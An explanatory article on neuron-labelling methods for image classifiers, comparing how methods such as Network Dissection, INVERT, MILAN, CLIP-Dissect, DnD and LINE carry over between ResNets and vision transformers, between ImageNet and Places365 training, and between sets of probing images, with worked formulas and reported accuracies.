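# How well neuron-labelling methods carry over to other architectures and training datasets

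## Neurons, labels and the things that can change

Neuron labelling is a technique from interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. A labelling method takes one unit of a network, a neuron, and returns a short text such as "turtle" or "horizontal stripes". A label is good to the extent that it tells a reader which inputs activate the neuron and which do not. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced a labelling method called MILAN and used it to search for neurons that respond to human faces in networks trained on blurred faces. The paper also used MILAN to make a classifier more robust by deleting neurons that respond to text in the image.

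Researchers developed most of these methods on a handful of image classifiers. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) reports main experiments on two networks of the same family, one trained on pictures of objects and one on pictures of scenes. Whether the labels will be as good for a newer kind of network, or for one trained on quite different pictures, depends a good deal on what has changed.

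### One neuron and its label

ResNet-50 is an image classifier with 50 layers. Just before its final classification step, it condenses each image into 2,048 numbers, each the output of one neuron. To find out what neuron 1651 responds to, a researcher shows the network many thousands of images (the probing images), records the neuron's output on each (its activation) and sorts the images by activation. The neuron's label is usually based on the images with the highest activations.

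*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) shows the four images that activate neuron 1651 most, next to the labels from three different methods, all of which are "turtle". The label also passed a simple check. The neuron's average activation on five new turtle pictures from an image generator was 4.15, while only one in a hundred ordinary images pushes it above 1.94.

Many neurons are harder to label. For neuron 1364 of the same network, the three methods return "peacock", "buttons" and "toy dog". Generated images of peacocks activate it at 3.32 on average, bottle caps at 3.03, and "iridescence", a common theme suggested by a language model, at only 0.88. Perhaps the neuron responds to a visual pattern that peacocks and bottle caps share but English has no simple word for. Or it may be polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things.

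The top images also show only part of what a neuron responds to. When Oikarinen and Weng sampled images from further down the list, the labels fitted the top 0.1% quite well, but by the top 1% and 5% the images were only loosely related to them. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, because the validation set of ImageNet, a standard image collection, has only 50 images per class among 50,000. If a neuron responded to a single class, images of that class would fill only the top 0.1% of its list.

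Many methods choose labels from a vocabulary, a list of candidates fixed in advance. CLIP-Dissect normally uses the 20,000 most common English words, while some other methods use the class names of a dataset. Others write free text instead. Most recent methods also use at least one helper model, a separate trained model that does part of the labelling. It can be CLIP (which scores how well a text matches an image), a captioner, a language model or an image generator.

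### What counts as a neuron in a ResNet and in a transformer

A ResNet is a convolutional network. Each layer slides a set of small filters over the image, and each filter produces a channel, which is a grid with one number for each position. "Res" stands for residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025), a review, credits these connections with making very deep networks trainable.

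In labelling work on ResNets, "neuron" nearly always means a whole channel. At the end of ResNet-50, a channel is a 7 by 7 grid of numbers for an image of the usual size. A function called ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, and the network then averages the 49 numbers into one. The neuron's activation is therefore never negative, and a value near zero is naturally read as the absence of the pattern.

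A vision transformer (ViT) instead cuts the image into square patches, 16 by 16 pixels in the common ViT-B/16, and turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers. An extra vector that belongs to no patch serves as a summary of the image. The vectors then pass through 12 blocks. In each block, an attention step mixes information between the vectors, and a small two-layer network, the MLP, processes each vector on its own. Each step adds its result to the vectors.

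This leaves at least two things that could be called a neuron. One is a unit of an MLP, and the other is a coordinate of the vector that passes from block to block, say number 357 of the 768. Such a coordinate does not go through a ReLU before it is read, and *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) notes the same about the inputs to a ViT's last linear layer. The values can therefore be negative, and often are. Zaigrajew and colleagues give an example from DINOv3, a recent vision transformer, in which one neuron averages 0.77 on generated images of cocker spaniels but −0.46 on pictures for a broader label about small animals. A ResNet channel cannot be negative after a ReLU. A method that ranks images by activation and looks only at the highest leaves unlabelled whatever a strongly negative value may mean.

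A ViT produces a separate vector for each patch, so researchers must also choose how to read the coordinate, for example from the summary vector or by averaging over patches.

Studies have not settled on one choice of layer:

- For MILAN, human annotators described the first 100 MLP units in each of the 12 layers of a DINO transformer. DINO is a training procedure that uses images without class labels.
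- Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, a benchmark for neuron labels, took a layer listed as "Features" for ViT-B/16 and "Layer 11" for a smaller DINO transformer.
- Zaigrajew and colleagues used the output of the encoder (the whole stack of blocks) for ViT-B/16, and for DINOv3 a layer named "norm".
- Oikarinen and Weng also worked at the encoder output of ViT-B/16, as did *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024).

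Different papers may use "ViT neurons" to mean different things, such as MLP units or coordinates of the encoder output. A good result on one is weak evidence about the other.

### Four things that can change

The running example is a pair of ResNet-50 networks with the same layers, each with 2,048 neurons at the end. One was trained on ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 object classes, and the other on Places365, which has 365 scene classes. In principle, the two networks differ only in their training dataset.

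There is no reason to expect a neuron's label to carry over between the ImageNet and Places365 networks. Training starts from random numbers, so neuron 1364 of one network has no particular relation to neuron 1364 of the other. In the ImageNet network, it is the peacock-and-bottle-cap neuron. In the Places365 network, LINE labels it "miniskirt" and CLIP-Dissect labels it "bathroom". A method's success rate across many neurons might still carry over.

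The training classes don't dictate what the neurons respond to. The Places365 network, which was trained on scenes, has a neuron for suspension bridges and one for weightlifting. Oikarinen and Weng found that the most easily named neurons of a ViT trained on ImageNet's objects tended to respond to locations such as kitchens and highways.

An example of a change of architecture is going from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16, with both trained on ImageNet. Comparisons with the DINO family isolate the effect of architecture less well, because the training procedure changes too. DINOv3 was also trained on different images, which are not public.

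The probing images can change while the target network, whose neurons are being labelled, stays the same. Oikarinen and Weng probed the ImageNet ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures that contains no birds. The network has output neurons for two species of heron, and the CIFAR-100 pictures that activated them most showed dolphins and dinosaurs. Oikarinen and Weng's method still found the right names, but a person captioning those pictures would probably not have written "heron". This difference in kind between the probing images and the training images is called a domain shift.

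The helper models' training data is the easiest of the four to overlook. MILAN's captioner learned from human descriptions of neurons in particular networks. Oikarinen and Weng found that a version trained only on neurons from Places365 networks struggled with concepts such as spiders when applied to the ImageNet ResNet-50. A version trained only on neurons from ImageNet networks labelled a bus neuron in a Places365 network "vehicles", which is correct but too generic. MILAN's tests of generalisation to new architectures and datasets make this kind of change, training the captioner on neurons from some networks and testing it on neurons from others.

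In practice the four rarely change one at a time. Kopf and colleagues tested labels on both ResNet-50s of the running example and matched each step of their set-up to the network's training dataset. They drew the probing images from each network's own training data, and the control images, against which they compared activations, from the matching validation set. For CLIP-Dissect they added the class names of the matching dataset to the vocabulary. They also changed the instruction to the image generator, asking for close-ups of objects in one case and plain photos in the other. Each choice is sensible on its own, but together they mean that a gap between the two networks cannot be put down to the training dataset alone.

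Zaigrajew and colleagues made some of these choices differently. For every network, they gave CLIP-Dissect only its common English words, without the added class names. Their own method starts from ImageNet's class names, even when the target network was trained on Places365.

The results for CLIP-Dissect show this difference. Both studies report AUC, the probability that an image of the labelled concept activates the neuron more than a control image does, where 0.5 is chance. The average AUC was lower for the ResNet-50 trained on Places365 than for the one trained on ImageNet in the tests by Kopf and colleagues (0.92 against 0.95), but higher in those by Zaigrajew and colleagues (0.89 against 0.87). The studies disagree on the direction of the effect, but neither gap is clearly more than sampling noise. One study tested 50 neurons per network and the other 100, and scores varied widely between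 neurons.

### Three reasons for a worse score

If a method scores clearly worse on the Places365 network than on the ImageNet one, the result could mean three different things.

The method may really be labelling worse, meaning that it missed a better description of the neuron. Neuron 1255 of the Places365 ResNet-50 is an example. Zaigrajew and colleagues first tried ImageNet's class names on it, and the best was "pool table", with an average activation of 0.88 on generated images, followed by "dumbbell" and "barbell". A language model then added "weightlifting", which is not an ImageNet class, and this raised the average activation to 1.46. A method confined to the class names would have stopped at "pool table". Across all the networks in that study, a quarter of the winning labels came from outside the starting vocabulary. A longer word list or a better helper model can fix this kind of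 failure.

Alternatively, the network may have fewer neurons that anyone could name. Oikarinen and Weng counted 77.8% of neurons as interpretable in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 69.7% in a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, using a cut-off on their method's own matching score that they set with the help of human ratings. The networks differ in both depth and training dataset, so we can't tell which explains the gap. If the gap is real, a method could label every nameable neuron equally well in both networks and still have a lower average score across all neurons in the second.

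These two explanations are hard to tell apart, because a neuron may have a good label that no method has found. Someone with only the ImageNet class names might have dismissed neuron 1255 as an incoherent mix of pool tables and barbells, even though "weightlifting" was a good label for it.

The remaining possibility is that scores are not comparable across networks, so equally good labels get different scores. Suppose the label for the weightlifting neuron is tested with control images from Places365, which includes indoor gymnasiums. Some of these images will probably activate the neuron strongly, and the generated pictures of weightlifters would have to activate it even more strongly for the label to score well. Control images from ImageNet would include close-ups of barbells and dumbbells, so the score could differ even though the neuron and label are the same. Changing the architecture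 can also affect the score, because some scores divide by the spread of activations over the control images, and that spread may differ between activations that stop at zero and those that go well below it.

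## How the labelling methods work and what each depends on

A labelling method needs a record of what activates the neuron and a source of words to describe it. The words may come from people who annotated images, from a captioning model trained on human descriptions, or from a model such as CLIP that scores how well images match text. The newest methods get their words from a language model and test them on generated images. The source of the words largely determines how well a method works on a new network or new images.

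### Labels from annotated images

In 2017, David Bau and colleagues published Network Dissection, the first automatic method for labelling neurons. It compares where in an image a neuron is active with where a concept appears. To supply the concept locations, the researchers built Broden, a dataset of images with human-annotated masks that show which pixels belong to each concept, such as "car".

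Oikarinen and Weng describe the procedure. A researcher runs all of Broden's images through the network, records the neuron's activation at every position of its grid, and finds the threshold that only the top 0.5% of those activations exceed. Interpolation then enlarges each grid to the size of Broden's masks, and every pixel above the threshold goes into a second mask, the neuron's own. The score for a concept is the intersection over union (IoU) of the two masks across all images:

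IoU = pixels in both masks ÷ pixels in at least one mask

The IoU ranges from 0 for masks that never overlap to 1 for identical masks. A neuron counts as a detector for the concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

The 0.04 cut-off is stricter than it sounds, because the 0.5% threshold limits how high the score can go. The neuron's mask covers roughly 0.5% of all pixels, whatever the neuron responds to. If a concept fills 5% of the pixels and the mask lies wholly inside it, the IoU is 0.5 ÷ 5, or 0.1. If the concept fills 12.5% of the pixels, the IoU is at most 0.04 and the neuron fails the cut-off. It also fails for any concept that fills less than 0.02% of the pixels. In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) raise another concern about IoU: the winning scores are often so small that a label could be due to chance.

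Network Dissection needs a spatial map, which a ResNet channel supplies directly. In a vision transformer, the summary vector has no position in the image. The patch vectors form a grid, but attention mixes information between them, so a high value at one patch need not mean that the pattern is there. Bykov and colleagues describe Network Dissection as applicable mainly to convolutional neurons.

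It is also limited to Broden's concepts, which suit some training datasets better than others. Oikarinen and Weng found 267 of the 365 Places365 class names among Broden's labels, but they could not run the same exact-match test on an ImageNet network because Broden lacks ImageNet's labels. Adding a concept requires annotating pixels in new images. A 2020 version replaces the human annotations with a segmentation model, which marks objects in a picture automatically, but this version can use only the concepts that the segmentation model learned.

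INVERT, Bykov and colleagues' method, still uses annotated images but not masks. The annotations only have to show whether a concept is present somewhere in an image. The method also requires one number per image for each neuron, which for a convolutional channel is normally the average over its grid. For a ViT-B/16, the researchers read the number from the summary vector.

INVERT then uses AUC to measure how well the neuron detects each concept. It pairs every image that has the concept with every image that lacks it, and the AUC is the fraction of pairs in which the image with the concept activates the neuron more. Suppose two dog pictures activate a neuron at 3 and 1, and three pictures without dogs activate it at 2, 0 and 0. The dog picture has the higher activation in five of the six pairs, so the AUC for "dog" is 5/6, or about 0.83. INVERT returns the concept with the highest AUC.

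INVERT's score depends only on the order of the activations, so it doesn't matter whether they stop at zero, as in a ResNet, or go far below it, as in a transformer. However, the paper's formula counts a tie as a failure, which could matter for a neuron that outputs exactly zero on many images. The score also uses every image, not just those with the highest activations.

For networks trained on ImageNet, INVERT's vocabulary was the 1,000 class names plus 473 broader categories, such as "motor vehicle", from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. INVERT can join these with AND, OR and NOT. Trying every combination would take too long, so a beam search builds them one concept at a time and keeps only the best few at each step.

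INVERT's search usually returns a narrow label, but the user can get a broader one by requiring it to cover a minimum share of the images. For one neuron of a ResNet-18, the search returned "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which had an AUC of 0.96 but fit only 0.3% of the images. When the researchers required a label to cover at least 1% of the images, they got a formula built from "public transport", "motor vehicle" and "NOT car", and the AUC fell to 0.82.

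INVERT includes a significance test of whether activations differ between images with and without the concept by more than chance would explain. The researchers use the usual 5% level. Passing this test alone is weak evidence for a label chosen as the best of 1,473 candidates.

The larger risk is that the right concept isn't among the candidates. INVERT first labelled neuron 154 of an ImageNet ResNet-18 "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues then added 50 images with random Chinese text watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, and the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99, although the network was the same. INVERT always returns its best candidate, and nothing about the first label showed that a better concept was missing. The same error could occur with a network trained on scenes if the only labelled images show ImageNet's objects. Adding a missing concept takes less work than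 making pixel masks, since fifty images were enough here, but someone has to suspect the concept first.

### Labels from a trained captioner

MILAN does not choose labels from a fixed list. As *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* explains, it starts from the 15 images that activate the neuron most and marks the regions where the activation is above the neuron's 99th percentile. These marked regions are the only information about the neuron that MILAN uses.

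Two helper models then judge possible descriptions. A captioner estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person shown the regions E would describe them with the text d. A language model estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use that text for any neuron at all. Both learned from people's descriptions of neurons in seven networks. The score of a description is

score(d) = log p(d | E) − λ · log p(d)

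where λ sets how heavily common descriptions lose out. With λ = 1, this is the pointwise mutual information between the description and the regions, a measure of how much more probable the description becomes once the regions are known. That version tended to produce broken English, because it penalises ordinary words such as "the". MILAN therefore uses λ = 0.2 and considers only the 50 descriptions that a beam search through the captioner's most probable texts turns up.

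One neuron in the paper responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. Suppose that across all neurons people write "animals" 100 times as often as "grass near animals". With λ = 0.2, MILAN chooses "animals" if the captioner assigns it more than 2.5 times the probability of the longer description for these regions, since 100 to the power 0.2 is about 2.5. With λ = 1, it would have to be more than 100 times as probable. MILAN's correction for generic descriptions is therefore fairly mild, which may be one reason Oikarinen and Weng often found its labels too generic. The modest size of its training data could also explain this.

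In principle, a new architecture should affect MILAN less than new images. The captioner's only input is images with marked regions, so it can be applied to any unit that yields them. The paper includes MLP units of a transformer for this reason. But if a transformer's regions were scattered patches and a ResNet's were compact blobs, the transformer's regions would be unfamiliar input for the captioner even when the subject was familiar.

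New images are a more obvious problem, because the captioner may not have learned the words to describe them. In the paper's examples of failures, MILAN called brass instruments noodle dishes, gave vague phrases such as "similar color patterns", or described the surroundings instead of the marked regions. A better captioner trained on ordinary caption datasets can't simply replace the old one, because those datasets describe whole scenes in single images. MILAN needs descriptions of what several regions have in common, and someone would have to collect more of these.

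### Labels from CLIP

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and phrases into vectors. Training on pairs of images and texts pushed the vectors of each image and its matching text together. The inner product of an image's vector and a phrase's vector therefore measures how well the two match, even if nobody has labelled the image.

CLIP-Dissect has three steps:

1. Compute the concept-activation matrix P. It has one row per probing image and one column per label, and each entry is the inner product of the image's vector and the label's vector.
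2. Record one number per probing image for each neuron.
3. Give each neuron the label whose column of P best matches the neuron's activations.

The first step does not use the target network, so the same matrix can work for both a ResNet and a transformer, as long as the probing images and vocabulary stay the same.

The difficulty is in measuring how well the two columns of numbers match. Oikarinen and Weng tried cosine similarity, but it performed poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. They settled on SoftWPMI, which is related to MILAN's score and needs no training.

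It first turns each row of P into probabilities by multiplying the entries by 10, taking the exponential of each, and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For image x, p(t | x) is the probability CLIP assigns to the label t out of the whole vocabulary.

Each image also gets a weight w(x), the probability that it truly belongs among the neuron's example images. The weight depends on the image's rank alone. It falls evenly from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all the others. The fit of a label to a neuron is the product, over all images, of

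1 + w(x) · (p(t | x) − 1)

This factor is 1 when w(x) is 0, so the image has no effect, and it is p(t | x) when w(x) is 1. In between, it is the average of these two values, weighted by the probability of each case. Keeping w(x) below 1 also prevents a single bad match from ruling out a label. If CLIP gives the label almost no probability on the top image, the factor is still 0.002, and on the hundredth image it is 0.03.

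The full score is

SoftWPMI(t) = log fit(t) − λ · log(average fit of t over all neurons in the layer)

with λ = 1. The second term takes away the advantage of a label that fits every neuron.

This example uses three images, the labels "dog" and "grass", and a layer with two neurons, A and B. All the numbers are invented, and the weights are further apart than in the real method.

| Image | P, "dog" | P, "grass" | p(dog) | p(grass) | Weight for A | Weight for B |
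|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Dog in a meadow | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Empty lawn | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.9 |

For neuron A, the fit of "dog" is (1 − 0.9 × 0.55) × (1 − 0.8 × 0.50), which is 0.505 × 0.6, or 0.303. The fit of "grass" is 0.595 × 0.6, or 0.357. Fit alone would give neuron A the label "grass", although it does not respond to the empty lawn.

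For neuron B, the same calculation gives 0.147 for "dog" and 0.536 for "grass". The averages over the two neurons are 0.225 for "dog" and 0.447 for "grass". Neuron A's scores are log(0.303 ÷ 0.225) = 0.30 for "dog" and log(0.357 ÷ 0.447) = −0.22 for "grass", so its label is "dog".

The correction worked in this case because neuron B shows what an ordinary grass neuron looks like. The correction also makes a neuron's label depend on the rest of its layer. If most neurons in a layer responded to dogs, "dog" would lose much of its advantage as a label for all of them. So two neurons that behave identically could in principle get different labels in different networks or in different layers of one network.

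The scale of the activations has no such influence, since SoftWPMI uses only the ranks of the top 100 images. Strongly negative values therefore have no effect.

The number of top-activating images is also fixed, at 100. The ImageNet validation set has 50 images per class, so if a neuron responds to a single class, images from that class can make up at most half of the 100. The rest are the images that activate the neuron next most strongly, and they get nearly the same weights. With a different probing set, the 100 images might cover one concept or a dozen.

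Oikarinen and Weng name two main limitations of CLIP-Dissect. It reduces each activation map to one number, which makes low-level patterns such as textures harder to detect. It also works well only on images and concepts that CLIP handles well, so it might need changes to work on astronomical images, for example. A CLIP-like model trained for the domain could replace CLIP without changing the algorithm.

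FALCON (Kalibhat et al., 2023) also relies on CLIP but tries to keep the spatial information. According to *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, it crops the images that most activate the neuron to their most important regions and matches the crops with concepts. It also collects counterfactual images, which resemble the top images but barely activate the neuron. These serve a similar purpose to neuron B in the toy case. If lawns with dogs activate the neuron and empty lawns do not, "grass" is a poor label.

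FALCON's crops favour concepts that fit into a small region over those that fill the whole picture, such as a type of scene. This could matter for a network trained on Places365. FALCON also needs a tool such as Grad-CAM to find the important regions, which Zaigrajew and colleagues say restricts it to certain network structures. It is the only one of the seven methods in their comparison that they do not class as independent of the architecture.

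### Labels tested on generated images

The methods described so far choose a label by how well it fits existing images. If every dog in the probing images stands on grass, matching labels to those images cannot show whether a neuron responds to dogs or to grass. With an image generator, a researcher can make one image of a dog on a sofa and another of an empty lawn, then measure which one activates the neuron.

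*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* introduces Describe-and-Dissect (DnD), which uses generated images to choose between a few finished descriptions of a neuron. DnD first adds crops of the most activating images to the probing set, so that the new list of top images can contain both whole pictures and details. The captioning model BLIP then describes each top image, and the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo writes five candidate descriptions of what most of the captions have in common.

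Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then generates ten pictures for each candidate. The target network processes all 50, and DnD ranks them by the neuron's activation. DnD then scores each candidate by averaging the squares of its five best ranks, which makes poor ranks count more heavily. A candidate whose pictures take the first five places gets (1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 25) ÷ 5 = 11, while one with ranks 6, 8, 9, 12 and 15 gets 110.

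The candidates then receive 4, 3, 2, 1 or 0 points in order of this average, with 4 for the lowest. DnD multiplies the points by the CLIP similarity between the candidate's generated pictures and the neuron's original top images, so the candidate with the strongest activations does not always win. For example, if the first-placed candidate has a similarity of 0.60 and the second-placed one has 0.85, the first scores 2.4 and the second 2.55. The multiplication protects against generated pictures that activate the neuron by accident, but it also makes the label depend again on the probing images, which the test was supposed to prevent.

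DnD isn't limited to a fixed vocabulary, but it depends on four helper models. If BLIP can't caption a specialised picture accurately, the language model has only poor captions to summarise, and the generator never receives the right description. The researchers also tried replacing BLIP's captions with single words, which CLIP chose for each picture from a list of 20,000 common words. The labels for output-layer neurons were almost as close to the class names as before. The labels for intermediate-layer neurons became noticeably less expressive, which fits the idea that fewer of those neurons can be described in one word.

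Researchers disagree about the crops. DnD uses them because CLIP-Dissect ignores where in the image a neuron is active, and it also keeps the whole images because FALCON relies too heavily on local detail. Zaigrajew and colleagues suspect that crops do more harm than good, because the captioner can describe fragments only in broad terms, as in the label "various perched creatures". Their comparison can't show whether crops help or harm, because DnD differs from their own method in almost every step, and DnD's cropping code has a bug on vision transformers.

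That method, LINE, uses no captions at all. It keeps a scoreboard of concepts with a score for each, and improves it in a loop:

1. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the scoreboard and proposes one new concept of one to three words.
2. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, draws five pictures of the concept with varying camera angles and lighting.
3. The target network processes the pictures, and the average activation of the neuron becomes the concept's score.
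4. The concept joins the scoreboard with its score.

After ten rounds, LINE gives the language model the three best concepts, and the model proposes a broader one that covers them. LINE scores this concept in the same way and returns the highest-scoring concept overall. LINE uses average activation instead of AUC for scoring because AUC needs a set of control images and often reaches its maximum, where it can't distinguish a good concept from a slightly better one.

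LINE needs only one number per image and no access to the network's weights, so it can label a transformer coordinate as easily as a ResNet channel. Like CLIP-Dissect, it ignores strongly negative activations. It also depends on the image generator being able to draw what the language model proposes. The generator may fail to draw an abstract phrase such as "weighted axis", and a correct label would then get a low score.

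### Where LINE's search starts

The language model in LINE receives only names and scores, not images, so the names it starts with matter a great deal. LINE takes these from ImageNet. It runs 50 validation images for each of the 1,000 classes through the target network, keeps the five class names with the highest average activation, and adds five at random. It then scores all ten again on generated images.

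Zaigrajew and colleagues justify this choice by saying that ImageNet's labels closely resemble the target network's training distribution. That is true of ImageNet-trained networks, but not of the Places365 networks, whose seeds also came from ImageNet's labels. The starting scoreboard for neuron 1255, the weightlifting neuron of the Places365 ResNet-50, has "pool table", "dumbbell" and "barbell" above seven other ImageNet classes: "parallel bars", "leonberg" (a dog breed), "Christmas stocking", "beer glass", "pier", "leaf beetle" and "chocolate sauce".

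The search succeeded here because three of the seeds were close to the answer. In the second round, the language model proposed "flat surface", which scored only 0.11. In the third, it linked pool tables and dumbbells to exercise equipment and proposed "weightlifting". None of the seven later rounds scored higher, and three of the ten rounds repeated a seed. The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored less than half as much as "weightlifting". Zaigrajew and colleagues note that the loop focused on weightlifting at the expense of other ideas, so it might have missed a second, unrelated thing that the neuron responds to.

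Zaigrajew and colleagues report a case in which the seeds did not help. Feature 755 belongs to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input images. It is one of five features associated with a bias in how the network recognises the class "bathing cap". LINE labelled it "graduation attire", but the pictures for that label produced comparatively low activations. The researchers say this happened because the seeds were unrelated to what the feature responds to and because the feature is hard to describe.

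The label "graduation attire" comes from LINE itself, so it is not independent evidence of what the feature detects. DEXTER, a competing method, labelled the same feature "population", which does little to clarify it. Both the network and the seeds come from ImageNet, so the case shows that poor seeds can be a problem even without a change of training dataset. The risk is presumably greater for a Places365 network, whose neurons may respond to scenes that don't closely resemble any of ImageNet's objects.

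Some evidence suggests that the search can recover from weaker seeds. When Zaigrajew and colleagues randomly removed 90% of the class names, the average AUC fell by at most 0.06, and the loop produced up to 58% of the final labels. But a random tenth of ImageNet's classes still covers animals, vehicles, furniture and food, and the experiment added no names from another domain. A more direct test would be to label a Places365 network using scene names as seeds, then compare the labels with those from the usual seeds.

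### Weighted sums of concepts

Most of these methods give each neuron one label, which doesn't suit a polysemantic neuron. INVERT can address this by joining concepts with "OR". Zaigrajew and colleagues tried joining LINE's three best concepts with "AND". This usually scored better, but they did not adopt it as their main method because the labels could be overly complicated or consist of synonyms.

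The two researchers who developed CLIP-Dissect proposed a numerical alternative in 2024, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*. A linear explanation describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. An invented example would be

activation ≈ 0.6 × "pool table" + 1.2 × "weightlifting"

where each concept stands for a number that says how strongly it is present in the image. A single label says nothing about how two concepts compare in importance, whereas the weights do. If weights may be negative, such a sum could even describe what pushes a transformer coordinate below zero.

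The same paper proposed testing descriptions by simulation, which Zaigrajew and colleagues also used to check their own labels. A separate model, SigLIP, which is similar to CLIP, receives only the description and predicts the neuron's activation on every image in a set. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and real activations, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relation. The test covers the whole range of activations, but its accuracy is limited by how well SigLIP recognises what the images show.

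### What each method needs

The last column of the table follows from how the methods work and is not a measured result.

| Method | Unit it accepts | Vocabulary | Helper models | Shift that should hurt most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Channel with a spatial map | Broden's annotated concepts | None in the original version | Architecture: units without a map |
| INVERT | One number per image | Dataset labels, joined by AND, OR and NOT | None | Training dataset: concepts without labelled images |
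| MILAN | Unit that yields images with marked regions | Free text | Captioner and language model trained on human descriptions | Training dataset: subjects that its captioner never learned |
| CLIP-Dissect | One number per image | Any word list, usually 20,000 English words | CLIP | Probing images: pictures that CLIP handles poorly |
| FALCON | Unit in a network structure that its cropping tool supports | Supplied list of concepts | CLIP | Architecture: structures that the tool does not support |
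| DnD | One number per image, plus a map for the crops | Free text | BLIP, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Stable Diffusion, CLIP | Probing images: pictures that BLIP cannot caption |
| LINE | One number per image | Free text, starting from ImageNet's class names | Llama 3.1 8B, Stable Diffusion XL | Training dataset: concepts far from the seeds or hard to draw |
| Linear Explanations | One number per image | Weighted sum of concepts | SigLIP, for the simulation test | Probing images: pictures that SigLIP handles poorly |

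## Controlled tests with known labels and exchanged probing images

Nobody knows the right label for most neurons, so it is hard to tell whether a method got worse when the network or the images changed. The last layer of a classifier is an exception because it has one neuron per class. Training raises the "sea lion" neuron's activation on pictures of sea lions and lowers it on everything else, so "sea lion" is the right label. A researcher can keep the network fixed, exchange the probing images and count how many labels a method still gets right. Kopf and colleagues used such neurons to check their benchmark, but earlier work used them to check the labels themselves.

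The class name describes the neuron correctly only to the extent that the network learned the class. If a "bathing cap" neuron partly responds to swimming pools, the test still counts "bathing cap" as the only correct answer.

### Scoring labels for output neurons

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of neurons that receive their exact class name. It is meaningful only if the class names are in the method's vocabulary. For other cases, Oikarinen and Weng measure how close the label is in meaning to the class name. The score is the cosine similarity between the vectors that a text encoder produces for the two.

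The similarity scores come from CLIP's own text encoder and from mpnet, a general-purpose model for comparing sentences. CLIP similarities lie in a narrow band. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, Network Dissection's poor labels still get 0.69, while near-perfect labels get 0.99. With mpnet, the same two sets of labels get 0.30 and 0.97. The mpnet score is also safer for judging CLIP-Dissect, because that method uses CLIP to pick its labels.

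### The same neurons with other probing images

Oikarinen and Weng labelled all 1,000 output neurons of the ImageNet ResNet-50 with CLIP-Dissect, using the 1,000 class names as the vocabulary. They repeated this with four sets of probing images and four similarity functions, which match a neuron's activations to a label. The work dates from 2023, and newer CLIP-like models might raise all the figures, so the differences between the figures matter more than their absolute values.

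| Similarity function | ImageNet validation | ImageNet validation + Broden | Broden | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 15.9% | 11.4% | 5.7% | 8.5% |
| Rank reorder | 89.8% | 89.9% | 57.5% | 36.3% |
| WPMI | 87.0% | 86.9% | 47.1% | 23.8% |
| SoftWPMI | 95.0% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 46.2% |

With SoftWPMI, the method's standard choice, accuracy falls from 95.0% to 46.2% when CIFAR-100 replaces the ImageNet validation images. The network, neurons and vocabulary stay the same, so the change in images must cause the drop. The ImageNet validation set and the CIFAR-100 training set both have 50,000 images, but the ImageNet set has 50 photographs of every class that the neurons were trained to detect, while CIFAR-100 has tiny pictures of only 100 classes. Even so, 46.2% is far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing.

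Unsuitable images do little harm as long as suitable ones are present. Adding Broden to the validation images doesn't change SoftWPMI's accuracy, probably because few Broden images get into the top 100 it uses. But plain cosine similarity uses every image, and its accuracy drops from 15.9% to 11.4%. This favours a broad mixture of probing images over a single dataset when a network's training data is unknown.

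The other two functions show how misleading a test on matching images can be. Rank reorder reassigns the neuron's activation values to the images in the order CLIP ranks them for a label, then measures how far the result is from the original. WPMI, the older form of SoftWPMI, treats the top 28 images as certain examples of the neuron's concept and ignores the rest. On ImageNet images, rank reorder and WPMI have similar accuracy, at 89.8% and 87.0%. On CIFAR-100, rank reorder is right about 1.5 times as often as WPMI, and SoftWPMI's lead over WPMI grows from 8 points to 22.

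WPMI's settings may explain part of this. Oikarinen and Weng chose the settings, including the 28 images, that gave the best results on the output neurons of a ResNet-50. A cut-off of 28 suits a probing set with 50 images per class, but there is no reason to expect it to suit CIFAR-100. A method tuned on ImageNet images can lose accuracy on other datasets just because its settings don't suit them.

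### Naming dogs without pictures of dogs

CIFAR-100 contains no dogs or birds. Using CIFAR-100 as probing images, CLIP-Dissect still gave the exact breed name to 46 of the ResNet-50's 118 output neurons for dog breeds (39%) and the exact species name to 22 of its 59 output neurons for bird species (37%).

The method can do this because CLIP gives every image a score for every label, even when the image doesn't show the labelled object. Suppose the "husky" neuron is probed with CIFAR-100, which includes wolves. Its most activating images will probably be wolves, and CLIP will score "husky" higher than "chihuahua" for them. "Timber wolf", which is also an ImageNet class, should score higher still. But if wolves are the top images for many dog neurons, "timber wolf" will fit all of those neurons, and SoftWPMI will lower its score because it penalises labels that fit many neurons. "Husky" fits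 fewer neurons, so it can end up with the highest score. This example is hypothetical, but the same reasoning would explain how the two heron neurons got their names from images of dolphins and dinosaurs.

Network Dissection can't match a neuron to a concept that is absent from the probing images. If no pixel in those images is labelled "husky", the concept's mask doesn't overlap with any neuron's mask, so the IoU is zero for every neuron. INVERT would have no image of the concept to put into its pairs, so its AUC would be undefined.

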